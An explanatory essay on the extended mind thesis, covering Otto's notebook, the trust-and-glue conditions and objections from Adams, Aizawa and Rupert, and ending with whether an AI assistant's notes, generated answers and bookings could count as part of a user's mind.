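# The extended mind thesis and thinking with AI

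## What does the extended mind thesis say, and how does Otto's notebook support it?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can literally be part of a person's thinking, and even of their beliefs. It belongs to the philosophy of mind, which studies what thoughts, beliefs and experiences are and how they fit into the physical world. Nobody disputes that people think better with paper, calculators and calendars. On the more cautious *embedded view*, such tools help people think, but the thinking itself stays inside the organism. Defenders of the extended mind hold that some of these tools are part of the thinking. The debate began with notebooks and pocket calculators and now includes smartphones and AI assistants (products built on large language models that answer, remember or act for a user).

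The standard statement of the thesis is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's thirteen-page article *The extended mind* (1998). They wrote it in 1995, when they were colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. According to a footnote, they are listed in order of their degree of belief in the central thesis, with Clark first. Some readers concluded that Chalmers did not believe it. He corrected them in his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind* (2008), writing that he finds the thesis very attractive and that his confidence in it had grown in the decade since the article appeared.

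### Turning a shape

The argument starts with three people who each look at flat geometric shapes on a screen and judge whether they fit into sockets. The first can only rotate the shapes mentally. The second can either do that or press a button to rotate them on the screen, which is a little faster. The third, in a science-fiction future, can either rotate them mentally or use a brain implant that rotates them as fast as the computer does.

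According to Clark and Chalmers, about the same amount of cognition (mental processing such as remembering, recognizing or working something out) goes on in each case. The implant seems to be on a par with imagination. The button case involves the same computation as the implant, but split between a person and a computer. Anyone who counts the implant as cognitive but not the button needs a reason other than the implant's location inside the skull, because whether that location matters is the point in dispute.

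In Tetris, a video game in which falling pieces must slot into a growing wall, players can rotate a piece in their imagination or by pressing a button. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, timed players' keystrokes. A player can turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning it in imagination takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, which Clark and Chalmers round to 1,000. This estimate is rough because it comes from a pilot test on three players, but even its lower end is more than twice the roughly 300 milliseconds it takes to use the button.

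How players use the button is more revealing than its speed, which would only show that it is handy. If players turned pieces only to place them, a piece with four distinct orientations should need one and a half turns on average, but Kirsh and Maglio found that players turned them more than that. Players turned some pieces before they had fully entered the screen, which exposed the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They made these early turns more often when the visible part left both the shape and the position of the piece open. Occasionally, a player about to drop a piece from a great height first moved it to the side wall and back, apparently to check the column. This detour did nothing to get the piece to its slot. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves *epistemic actions*, physical actions whose main function is to make thinking easier, faster or more reliable, and distinguish them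 from *pragmatic actions*, which bring the agent closer to a physical goal.

Clark and Chalmers reason that if pressing the button does part of the work of recognizing a fit, the world outside the head deserves part of the credit. Under their rule, now known as the *parity principle*, an outside process that helps with a task is cognitive if people would call the same process cognitive without hesitation when it happened in the head. Clark later described this as a rule of thumb and compared it to a veil of ignorance, in which people judge what the process does before asking where it happens. The principle doesn't require the outside process to resemble anything in a real brain.

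Akagi (2009) points out a gap in this argument. The comparison works only if the implant counts as cognitive, and being in the head cannot be what makes it cognitive, since a stone lodged in someone's head would not be. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, helps to fill the gap with the case of a Martian born with the same fast-rotation machinery. Hardly anyone would deny that the Martian rotates shapes mentally. The argument still rests on intuitions about Martians, and Clark acknowledges that he relies on intuition when he applies the principle.

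### Active externalism

Player and game console form what Clark and Chalmers call a *coupled system*. Influence runs both ways between the person and the outside thing, every component plays an active causal role, and removing the outside component lowers performance much as removing part of the brain would. They claim that a coupled process of this sort counts as cognitive wherever its parts are. (Critics have called the step from "coupled to a mind" to "part of a mind" the coupling-constitution fallacy.)

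Clark and Chalmers call their view *active externalism* to distinguish it from the earlier externalism of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that a different chemical fills its rivers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* explains, the usual conclusion is that two physically identical people could have different beliefs when each thinks "water quenches thirst". Burge argued that the way a community uses a word like "arthritis" can make the same kind of difference. In those cases the outside factor is distant or historical, and the two people behave identically, whereas changing the outside part of a coupled system can change behavior immediately.

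One objection to the rotate button example is that the button stays behind when the player leaves the console, whereas real cognition is whatever a person can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers call this picture the Naked Mind and grant that there is something to it. But they point out that external tools can also be portable, as when engineers carried slide rules on their belts, and that the brain's own capacities come and go with sleep and drink. They think the objection supports a requirement of *reliable* coupling, meaning that the resource must generally be there when the person needs it. A notebook that its owner always carries can meet that requirement.

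### Inga, Otto and Twin Otto

So far the argument concerns processing. Someone could accept the Tetris argument and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences depend on the brain alone. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge this, then argue for the stronger claim that features of the environment can partly make up a person's beliefs. Readers often treat the two claims as one, as Akagi complains, but it is not obvious that either implies the other.

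Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Philosophers call this a *standing belief* (also a dispositional or non-occurrent belief), which a person holds while not thinking of it. An *occurrent* belief is one the person is currently thinking of. Most of a person's beliefs at any given moment are standing beliefs.

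Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. The entry does for him what memory does for Inga, because it is available when he needs it and guides what he does. They argue that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and they see no reason why only something inside the body could play that role.

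Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, lays the reasoning out in premises, which makes it easier to see where to resist:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same role in explaining his behavior as standing beliefs in his brain would.
2. Standing beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
3. Whatever plays the same role as one of a person's mental states is itself a mental state of that person.

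It follows that the notebook entries are among Otto's mental states, and the notebook that contains them is part of his mind.

One objection to premise 1 is that Otto at first believes only that the address is *in the notebook*, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only after he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the most common response. He and Chalmers answer that nobody explains Inga's walk this way. One could say that Inga believed her memory held the address, consulted her memory and so formed a belief about the museum, but mentioning beliefs about her memory adds nothing to the explanation. Otto uses his notebook as constantly and unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, so an explanation that brings in beliefs about the notebook every time he acts takes, in their phrase, "one step too many".

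This works well for Otto's walk across town but, as Chalmers concedes in the 2008 foreword, less well for the moment just before it, when Otto reaches for his notebook. He does so because he wants to get to the museum, does not know where it is, and believes that the notebook holds the address. This explanation treats Otto as not knowing the address, and it depends entirely on the step that was supposed to be unnecessary, his belief about the notebook. Chalmers concludes that whether Otto counts as having the belief about the museum beforehand can depend on what one is trying to explain, and he compares the shift to a drawing of a cube that flips as one looks at it. That is a partial retreat from 1998, when simplicity was supposed to show that Otto already had the belief. Chalmers thinks the core of the thesis survives because, for many purposes, the entry still explains Otto's conduct in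 the way that beliefs do, whatever one calls it.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin in, who some time ago wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so sets off for 51st Street. They hold that the twins have different beliefs even before they look at their notebooks, although nothing inside them differs. Gertler objects that the notebooks affect behavior only once each man has read his own, and by then the twins do differ inside, since each has a different occurrent belief. That is true, but a memory also affects Inga's behavior only once she recalls it. Gertler accepts this consequence and rejects premise 2. She holds that, strictly speaking, only occurrent states are mental, and that stored beliefs count as mental at best derivatively, whether they are in the head or outside it. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this view, which they call extreme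 but perhaps the most consistent way to deny that Otto has his belief. Its main drawback is that nearly everything a person knows would fall outside the mind proper.

### Three differences between Otto and Inga

Those who accept standing beliefs have to find another relevant difference between the two cases. Clark and Chalmers consider three candidates and judge them all shallow.

Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is reliable enough if Otto can easily get the information in most situations where it matters. Someone could steal the notebook, and he can't read it in the shower or in the dark, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and her beliefs don't vanish when she sleeps or has too much to drink. They admit that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it.

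One objection concerns bandwidth, because information probably flows much faster between Inga's memory and the rest of her brain than between a page and Otto's eyes. Clark and Chalmers reply with the case of Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has only a poor connection to her central systems. Lucy is slower, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. If she had to struggle to recall the address, with mixed results, one might hesitate to say she believes it.

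One objection is that Otto gets his information by perception, since he has to look at his notebook, while Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that if Otto and the notebook form one cognitive system, information passing between them moves within that system, so calling this transfer "perception" assumes that the notebook lies outside it. They add that the Terminator, in the film of that name, recalls information by seeing it displayed in his visual field, which seems no reason to deny that he remembers it.

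The answers on reliability and bandwidth hold up, but the answer on perception is weak. In the foreword, Chalmers calls it "too quick", since Otto plainly does see and read the notebook. He now thinks perception and action are the best place for an opponent to draw the boundary of the mind, and he has rewritten the thesis around this point. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, he notes that the original article never quite states one official thesis, and that the obvious candidate is too easy to accept. Even leading critics of the extended mind agree that a silicon circuit outside the skull could be part of a person's cognition if it were wired straight into the brain and did the same job as the damaged neural tissue it replaced. Chalmers's revised thesis is that something can be part of a person's mind even when the person reaches it only through perception and action, which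 these critics dispute.

### The trust-and-glue conditions

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, what else is part of someone's? Clark and Chalmers offer no general test. They list four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

1. Otto uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
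4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Later writers, including Record and Miller in *Taking iPhone Seriously*, call these the "trust and glue" criteria. The word "belief" applies less and less well as a case loses these features, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact of the matter, so the criteria are not a strict definition. Clark and Chalmers also doubt that the fourth belongs on the list, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without having endorsed them. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* lists only the first three, while his *Supersizing the Mind* restores the fourth and warns that dropping it could admit many unwelcome beliefs. Akagi thinks the whole list looks ad hoc, designed to include Otto while excluding embarrassing cases. That seems a fair description of how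 Clark and Chalmers arrived at the list, since they drew the features from a single example.

In 1998 they thought that the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Certain files on one's own computer might pass. A decade later Clark still ruled out Google on a phone, because users do not automatically endorse what it returns and have not endorsed it before. Chalmers, who had just bought an iPhone, was happy to call the phone part of his mind already: it held his phone numbers and the names of his favorite dishes. (The philosopher Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when they wrote the article and that smartphones have since made it true.)

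Other people can also be part of someone's extended mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might serve the other as the notebook serves Otto, and a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favorite meals. In a note to the online version of the article, Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife to remember them. They also extend the self, treating Otto as a combination of organism and notebook. On this view, interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

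Clark and Chalmers make no such claim for consciousness. They allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the body, and their argument requires only that much of the mind is not conscious at any given time. Clark later reviewed the arguments for an extended conscious mind in *Spreading the Joy* and found them flawed. Chalmers observes that nobody has described a convincing counterpart to the Otto case for experience, which would need two people who were identical inside but felt different because of something like a notebook. He does not rule out extended consciousness in principle, since a module worn on the belt could conceivably replace some of the neurons on which experience depends. But he guesses that consciousness needs direct access to information at a very high bandwidth, far higher than reading a page provides.

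## Does being coupled to a tool make it part of the mind?

The trust-and-glue conditions concern how Otto uses his notebook, not what goes on inside it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think leaving this out is the basic mistake in the extended mind thesis. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they make the point with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician.

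### The coupling-constitution fallacy

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark, Chalmers and several others of inferring *constitution* from coupling, where constitution means being part of something rather than merely causing or influencing it. They call this the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. As a counterexample, they point to the neurons that run to a muscle and release chemicals that make it contract. The neurons and the muscle are coupled, but the neurons are not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemicals is not part of the contraction. They also claim that, by Clark's reasoning, a rock would be part of a person's memory if that person carried it everywhere, used it a lot and trusted it implicitly.

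Adams and Aizawa hold that whether something belongs to a mind depends on what kind of process goes on inside it. This view requires a *mark of the cognitive*, an account of what distinguishes cognitive processes from all others. Defining a cognitive process as one coupled to a cognitive agent would not help, because one would then have to explain what makes the agent cognitive. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, but they propose two marks of their own.

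The first is *non-derived content*, the meaning a state has in itself rather than through convention or interpretation. Words, stop signs and gas gauges mean what they do because people have settled on those meanings. A thought about a tree, by contrast, is about a tree because it satisfies some natural condition, perhaps a causal one, though philosophers disagree about which. Adams and Aizawa hold that a cognitive process must involve at least some non-derived content. The handwriting in Otto's notebook has only conventional meaning. The shapes on a Tetris screen have no content of either kind, because they are the blocks to be rotated, not representations of them.

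The other mark is the kind of causal processing that psychologists find in brains. Human perception and memory follow their own laws. Under Weber's law, for example, the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size. Nothing suggests that pencils or notebooks follow these laws.

Neither mark requires a process to be inside the skull. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, call their position "contingent intracranialism". They hold that cognition could logically and physically extend beyond the brain, but that nobody has shown that it currently does. They can therefore accept the parity principle, agreeing that an outside process of the right kind would count as cognitive, while denying that tools like Otto's notebook contain one.

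Clark and his critics Adams and Aizawa disagree partly about how much the thesis was meant to claim. In his reply to them, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark denies that he and Chalmers said minds extend into tools all the time. He says they claimed only that minds would extend in circumstances that are easy to imagine and need no great leap in technology. Adams and Aizawa respond, in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, that many familiar theories of mind already allow that minds could extend, and that the radical claim is that they do extend in mundane cases of tool use. But Otto's notebook needs no new technology, so if Clark and Chalmers are right about him, contingent intracranialism is false of anyone who lives as he does.

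### Which argument commits the fallacy?

Clark also answers the joke with one of his own. Why did the V4 neuron (a cell in a monkey's visual cortex) think that there was a spiral pattern in front of it? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This joke is just as silly as the one about the pencil, yet the neuron surely is part of the monkey's visual processing. The silliness comes from asking whether a part thinks. Coupling was supposed to bring an object that is neither cognitive nor noncognitive on its own into a system that thinks, not to make the object itself think, and only the right kind of coupling does this. In Otto's case, the coupling keeps the address ready to guide his behavior as a standing belief would.

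Adams and Aizawa already had the trust-and-glue conditions in mind, so they made their rock always at hand and implicitly trusted. Calling some coupling "the right kind" doesn't explain why that kind turns a cause into a part, and they complain that Clark offers little more than a hint about what distinguishes the cognitive from everything else. The complaint is fair, but the rock is a poor test because it doesn't contain the museum's address and couldn't direct anyone to 53rd Street, however much its owner trusted it.

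Whether the 1998 article commits the fallacy depends on which of its arguments is meant. One passage infers that the whole process is cognitive directly from the features of a coupled system, which is the fallacy if the passage is taken alone. Pumping blood is not thinking, even though the heart and brain constantly influence each other and thinking stops soon after the heart does.

The Otto argument rests instead on two premises, that the notebook entry plays the role of a belief and that anything playing this role is a belief. It applies *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a belief or a pain is its typical causes and effects, not what it consists of. Coupling matters here only because an entry that Otto could not reach would not play the role. The argument may have a false premise, but it does not infer that the notebook is part of Otto's mind merely because the two interact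 causally. The Tetris argument also avoids this inference, as long as it rests on the likeness between the button and the implant and not just on the player's connection to the console. Aizawa (2010), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, thinks defenders generally accept that the simplest coupling arguments are bad but underestimate how often those arguments still appear in their literature. The 1998 article supports him to that extent, since it contains both the good argument and the bad one.

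Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the inference rather than disowning it. She argues that the point of the thesis is to use coupling to find the boundaries of a cognitive system, and that this looks like a mistake only to someone who has already fixed those boundaries at the skin. She points out that the neuron and the muscle are both parts of one neuromuscular system, though neither is part of the other. This is a good reply to that example, because the claim is that Otto's notebook and brain both belong to a larger system, not that the notebook is part of his brain.

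But that larger thing also has to be a mind, and for this Piredda requires more than coupling. The link must be reliable, and the person must produce something (a gesture, a written word) that feeds back into the same train of thought. She borrows a minimal mark of the cognitive from Clark, on which a process is cognitive if it supports intelligent behavior. Eating breakfast also supports intelligent behavior, so this mark is too loose to distinguish parts of the mind from the many other things that keep it going. Adams and Aizawa's demand for a better one therefore stands.

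Others have attacked the distinction between causing and constituting. A 2010 blog post, *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"*, quotes Richard Menary's summary of two such objections. Hurley objects that philosophers use the distinction without explaining it, and Ross and Ladyman object that mature sciences such as physics and economics don't use it. This line of argument is awkward for defenders of the extended mind thesis, because if there is no difference between a part of thinking and a cause of it, their thesis is no different from the embedded view.

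### Euler circles and Martian memory

Clark's best-known counterexample to the content condition is Euler circles, the overlapping circles that students draw to represent sets. By convention, the overlap stands for the members two sets share. But a person can solve a problem by picturing the circles, and the picture is then part of the person's thinking. Clark therefore argues that some of what goes into thinking has conventional meaning.

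Adams and Aizawa answer that he confuses circles on paper with circles in the head. The drawn circles get their meaning from convention, but it doesn't follow that the mental image does. People picture Euler circles this way only because someone invented them, but the same is true of cars, and that doesn't make the content of a thought about cars conventional. They add that a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because everyone can pick out the flag, whereas people cannot pick out a particular pattern of firing neurons and agree on what it will mean.

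That answers the circles example reasonably well, but Clark calls it his weaker one. His stronger example is a race of Martians whose brains store images of printed pages that they can recall and read later. The stored pages contain conventional text, much like Otto's notebook. Hardly anyone would deny that a stored page is part of the Martian's memory, even before the Martian reads it. Clark complains that Adams and Aizawa spent pages on the circles without commenting on this case.

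This case is damaging because of what Adams and Aizawa had already conceded. In 2001 they allowed that it was unclear how far every state in a cognitive process must have non-derived content, and they later explained that they meant to exclude only processes with none at all. But when Otto reads his notebook, his brain contains plenty of non-derived content. Whether the process "involves" such content therefore depends on whether one looks at the notebook alone or at Otto and the notebook together, which is what the two sides disagree about. The condition does show that a notebook could never be a mind by itself, but no one had suggested that it could.

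### One science for brain and tool

The demand for the right kind of processing is harder to meet. Adams and Aizawa doubt that there could ever be a science of brains-plus-tools, because tools as different as a piece of string, a rock and a DVD player have so little in common in how they process information. Clark replies that it is unwise to settle this by argument alone. The same kind of mathematical law describes the sizes of cities, the frequencies of words and the avalanches in sandpiles, so a general theory of storing, transforming and retrieving information might well cover both Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. He also suspects that the brain itself works in many different ways. Conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand seem to involve very different computations, so inner and outer processes may differ no more than inner processes differ from one another.

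Adams and Aizawa point out that they claimed only that the evidence is against such a science, not that it was impossible. They add that Clark has produced no law covering both people and their tools. They consider "information processing" too broad to help, since radios and DVD players also process information, though not as brains do. Their examples of what brains can do and phones and personal computers cannot included processing language and recognizing faces. Devices now do both, and language models reopen this part of the dispute. To the objection that the brain's own mechanisms are also varied, they reply that genes and biology allow it only a limited set, whereas people can make tools out of anything, to work on any principle.

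Adams and Aizawa go further and argue that even if the brain's processes had no unity at all, cognition would still be in the head as long as those processes differed from the ones outside. This goes too far, because if the inner processes shared no principle, only their location would mark them as cognitive, and Adams and Aizawa had promised not to rely on location. Their demand for a single interesting law that covers brains and tools together is stronger. Clark names the study of human-computer interaction as the beginnings of such a science, but the field's existence doesn't show that there is such a law.

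### Rupert's embedded view

Adams and Aizawa say little about how else to explain tool use. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) develops an alternative, the embedded view, on which tools help with thinking but are not part of it. Suppose someone wants to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. The brain could keep a detailed inner model of the room and search it for a match to the friend's face, but it takes much less work to glance around for signs of life. Psychologists who overlooked how the room's arrangement saves the brain work would think the brain uses more complex processes than it does. This explanation does not make the room part of the person's mind.

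Rupert argues that even if we can't understand thinking without its surroundings, it doesn't follow that the surroundings are part of thinking. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Because the embedded view departs less from existing science and common sense, he thinks we should prefer it unless the extended view explains something the embedded view cannot.

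Clark and Chalmers had said that counting Otto's entry as a belief would make the notion of belief more unified and more useful in explanation. Rupert tests this against research on memory. In one standard experiment, people memorize pairs of names, such as husbands and wives. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They learn these significantly more slowly than the first list, and more slowly than a list of entirely new names, because the old pairings interfere, an effect psychologists call *negative transfer*. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would not have this trouble, because the old entries wouldn't interfere with the new ones. They also wouldn't have a learning curve, since writing each pair down once is enough.

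The *generation effect* is the improvement in memory that comes from producing material oneself. Bobrow and Bower gave people pairs of words to remember, such as "cow" and "ball". Some read a ready-made sentence linking the two (the cow chased the ball) and others made up their own. Those who made up their own remembered the pairs significantly better. Someone who could look up the pairs in an open notebook should do equally well whoever wrote the sentence. Rupert also asks the reader to imagine talking with somebody who keeps track of the conversation on paper, writing frantically and leafing back to find what the other person said. Ordinary conversation depends on a fast inner record that no notebook can replace.

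The results about unaided memory are solid, but Rupert only predicted the results about notebooks and didn't run the experiments. It is hard to see how those experiments could come out otherwise. He allows that someone might build an external store that imitated these effects. The effects would be optional in such a store, whereas people relying on their own memories can't avoid them.

Piredda objects that Rupert, like Adams and Aizawa, treats what is typical of human memory as a requirement for all memory. An animal that could hold more or fewer items in mind than a human would still remember things. That is right, but it answers a claim about the definition of memory, and Rupert's main point is about explanation. If Otto keeps the pairs of names in his notebook and Sarah memorizes them, they will perform differently on a test, and the explanation will be that Otto looked them up, which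 is the step Clark and Chalmers called one too many.

### How much alike is alike enough?

The underlying problem is one of *grain*, or how detailed the description of memory's function should be. If the description includes negative transfer, the generation effect and similar features of human memory, Otto's notebook is not memory. If it includes only something like "stores information and makes it available later", the notebook qualifies, but so do many other things. Rupert observes that Otto can easily call directory assistance, does so whenever he needs a number, and believes what the operator tells him. Under the first three trust-and-glue conditions, Otto would therefore already have a belief about the phone number of every person listed. By the same reasoning, someone who lived in a library would know everything in its books.

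The fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, excludes the telephone directory from the mind. But conscious endorsement happens inside the organism. Rupert argues that if outside records count as part of the mind only once the inner mind has approved them, it seems more natural to regard them as tools that the inner mind uses. He admits that the condition doesn't contradict the thesis, which requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside the organism. But the condition does make the organism's boundary matter more than Clark and Chalmers wanted.

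In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak drew a harsher conclusion from the problem of grain, which he took as a reason to doubt functionalism itself. Functionalists want their theory to allow for Martians who have beliefs although their insides work quite differently from human ones, so they can't put the quirks of human memory into the definition. But a description coarse enough to include Martians also includes Otto's notebook and far more than Clark and Chalmers intended. If functionalists make the description finer to avoid this, the objections of Rupert and of Adams and Aizawa apply again, so neither description supports the modest extended mind thesis of 1998.

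*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* offers a way out of Sprevak's argument, though it doesn't much help the case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. It separates the question of what makes something a psychological state at all from the question of what makes it a belief. Human beliefs might have to connect in certain ways with consciousness and deliberate judgment, while Martians have their own family of connected states. A human's notebook may then fit into neither family. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham also criticizes Sprevak's argument but thinks Clark's fails too, because the everyday functionalism it starts from does not imply an extended mind. Rupert gives an example of how everyday thinking resists the extended view. "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach" sounds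 like a mistake, yet on that view Otto sees his memories daily.

So functionalists aren't forced to choose between the quirks of human memory and the whole library. Clark and Chalmers could use the trust-and-glue conditions as a middle grain, but they would need a reason for stopping there other than wanting to include Otto's notebook and exclude the telephone directory. They can't say that all real memories meet the conditions because, as Rupert notes, memories often fail to come when needed, and some arrive with a feeling of doubt. Kirchhoff similarly concludes in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from parity either let in too much or get stuck over the right level of grain.

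### Tools that complement the brain

Menary and John Sutton respond by giving up the idea that tools must resemble the brain. Their approach is known as the *second wave* of the extended mind, after a first wave based on parity. Sutton argues that outside resources extend the mind because they complement what the brain does. Menary's version, *cognitive integration*, emphasizes what people do with outside symbols, such as doing long multiplication on paper by a method learned at school. The brain handles the small steps, and the paper holds the carried digits and partial results that the person would otherwise forget.

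This makes Rupert's evidence less damaging to the thesis. A list on paper doesn't suffer from negative transfer, which is a good reason to write one. The differences between notebook and memory help explain why the two work so well together. The problem of grain no longer arises in the same form, because nobody has to show that the notebook is memory under some description.

But one thing can complement another without being part of it, as a nerve complements a muscle. A supporter of the embedded view can accept the whole account of long multiplication and still consider the paper an excellent tool rather than part of the mind. If the argument is that the paper is part of the mind because it contributes what the brain lacks, it commits the coupling-constitution fallacy as plainly as anything in "The Extended Mind" (1998).

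Menary has a better version. He objects that the accusation assumes a thinker who is already complete without the tool. He starts with the whole activity, the multiplication, and asks what its parts are. Writing down the digits is obviously one of them, and no one has to infer this from a causal link. This avoids the fallacy but raises the question of whether the whole activity is a *mental* process or, like cooking, an activity that includes one. Answering that requires a mark of the cognitive, which the second wave needs as much as the first did.

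Rupert would also ask what persists from one situation to the next. A child who learns to walk on one floor can then walk on others, and developmental psychologists want to explain the skill that the child carries from place to place. Likewise, somebody who has learned long multiplication can do it on any scrap of paper, which suggests that the skill belongs to the person and the paper is replaceable. Otto's notebook is not replaceable in this way, so it does better on this test than the scrap of paper. But it fits Menary's account less well, because Otto is supposed to have the belief even while the notebook is in his pocket and nobody is using it.

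## Can an AI assistant be part of its user's mind?

Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an AI assistant on his phone. He dictates notes to it, including the museum's address, and asks for them when he needs them. He also asks it things he never told it, such as which museum rooms are quietest on a weekday, and it generates an answer. Finally, he tells it to arrange a visit, and it works as an agent, choosing a day, buying a ticket and planning the route while he does something else.

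Clark writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources. In his lecture *Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?*, Chalmers asked whether and when language models can extend the mind. A single answer is unlikely, because Otto's three uses of the same product meet the trust-and-glue conditions to very different degrees.

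### One assistant, three uses

The table assumes that Otto always has his phone with him and relies on the assistant as habitually as he relied on the notebook.

| Condition | Returning a dictated note | Generating a new answer | Booking the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Easily accessible | Passes | Passes | Passes once the agent reports back |
| Automatically endorsed | Passes | Passes only if he accepts it unchecked | Passes only if he accepts it unchecked |
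| Endorsed in the past | Passes | Fails | Fails, except for the goal he set |

The dictated note can count as Otto's belief only if the assistant would return what he said, even when he was wrong. A notebook page shows the same words every time he opens it. An assistant may instead search his notes and give the result to a language model, which may also draw on its training when it writes the reply. Twin Otto wrote down 51st Street as the museum's address by mistake. If his assistant ignored the note and answered "53rd Street", he would get to the museum, but not because of his note.

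The new answer does not clearly meet the condition of past endorsement. Record and Miller describe Edgar, Otto's twin, who gets directions to the museum from a map application. Edgar may have endorsed the application, but he never endorsed these particular directions, and if an algorithm produced them, perhaps nobody did. If the condition were relaxed so that endorsing a source covered everything that comes from it, Rupert's telephone operator objection would apply again, because Otto would already believe whatever the model would tell him on any subject.

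Generated answers also raise a difficulty that the telephone directory doesn't. Otto was supposed to believe the address before he looked it up, and it was already in his notebook. Before he asks an AI assistant a new question, there may be no stored answer, only a model that would produce one. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that when they asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, it answered 1815 in March 2023 and 1502 in July. It would be odd to say that a trusting user's belief had shifted by three centuries between those dates without the user thinking about it. A defender could require that the model reliably give the same answer, but its answers to a vast number of questions Otto has never considered would also meet that requirement.

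The booking fits the conditions worst, because they concern information that a person uses, and the booking is an errand that the agent carries out. Suppose the agent picks Thursday at two. If Otto consults the assistant before making any plans, the booking will guide him just as a notebook entry would, and he will turn down a lunch invitation for Thursday. Without the fourth condition, he would count as having believed that he was going on Thursday before he read the confirmation. Clark and Chalmers doubted that this condition belonged on the list, but agents make it hard to drop.

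### The endorsement dilemma

The assistant meets the third condition when Otto accepts whatever it generates, which is often careless. It no longer meets the condition once he checks its answers, as a responsible user would.

Record and Miller developed this argument for phones with satellite navigation, starting from a concession by Clark. The philosopher Kim Sterelny had objected that people keep notebooks and similar records in a shared world where others can tamper with them, so a careful user has to be on guard. Clark granted that if Otto became suspicious and started double-checking his notebook, it would stop being a clear part of his mind, but he thought this would rarely happen.

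Record and Miller cite Brown and Laurier's study of the everyday troubles of navigating by GPS. Directions come too late at highway speed, miss recent roadwork, or lead to the wrong place because someone typed in the wrong destination. Skilled drivers look over the route before leaving, compare the directions with road signs, and ignore the voice when they turn off for fuel. Drivers who trust the device completely sometimes end up on train tracks or in the sea. Requiring users to trust a device without checking it therefore makes the device part of the careless driver's mind but not the skilled driver's, which seems backwards. It also makes the mind's boundary depend on the stakes, since people should check more when they have more to lose.

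Clark has replied that checking need not be conscious, because the brain constantly weighs the reliability of its sources without our noticing. Record and Miller answer that a responsible user must sometimes be able to say what is wrong with a route, not just sense that something is. They are more open to another solution, in which drivers automatically trust the combination of the device and their habitual glance at the road signs, though they consider this a dramatic reinterpretation of the condition.

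A simpler reply, which Record and Miller mention and Clark did not use, is that Inga's memory is still hers when she doubts it. By the same reasoning, a smudged entry that makes Otto hesitate could still be part of his mind. This seems the best answer for the notebook and for dictated notes. It helps less with generated answers, because loosening the trust condition makes it even harder to exclude the telephone operator.

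Language models make the dilemma worse in one respect, because a chatbot's answer often comes with nothing to compare it with, whereas drivers pass road signs anyway. Heersmink and colleagues argue that users struggle to match their trust to a model's reliability because they can't see what data went into it or why it gave a particular answer, and because its replies are so fluent and confident that they read like the word of a knowledgeable person. When people can't follow an expert's reasoning, they can still consider the expert's track record, biases and standing among other experts. All of these are harder to judge for a model because it is opaque. Heersmink and colleagues add that users can still compare an answer with what they already know, or with other sources.

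Heersmink and colleagues' examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT gave them a reference to a nonexistent article on "Cognitive scaffolding and the extended mind". Assistants that search the web and link to their sources have since made checking easier, but this only helps users to be responsible, and responsible users fail the condition. Heersmink and colleagues recommend that chatbots show their sources and indicate how confident they are, and they accept that this will interrupt the conversation. Otto's notebook resembled Inga's memory because he used it unthinkingly, so a safer assistant would be a worse candidate for being part of its user's mind.

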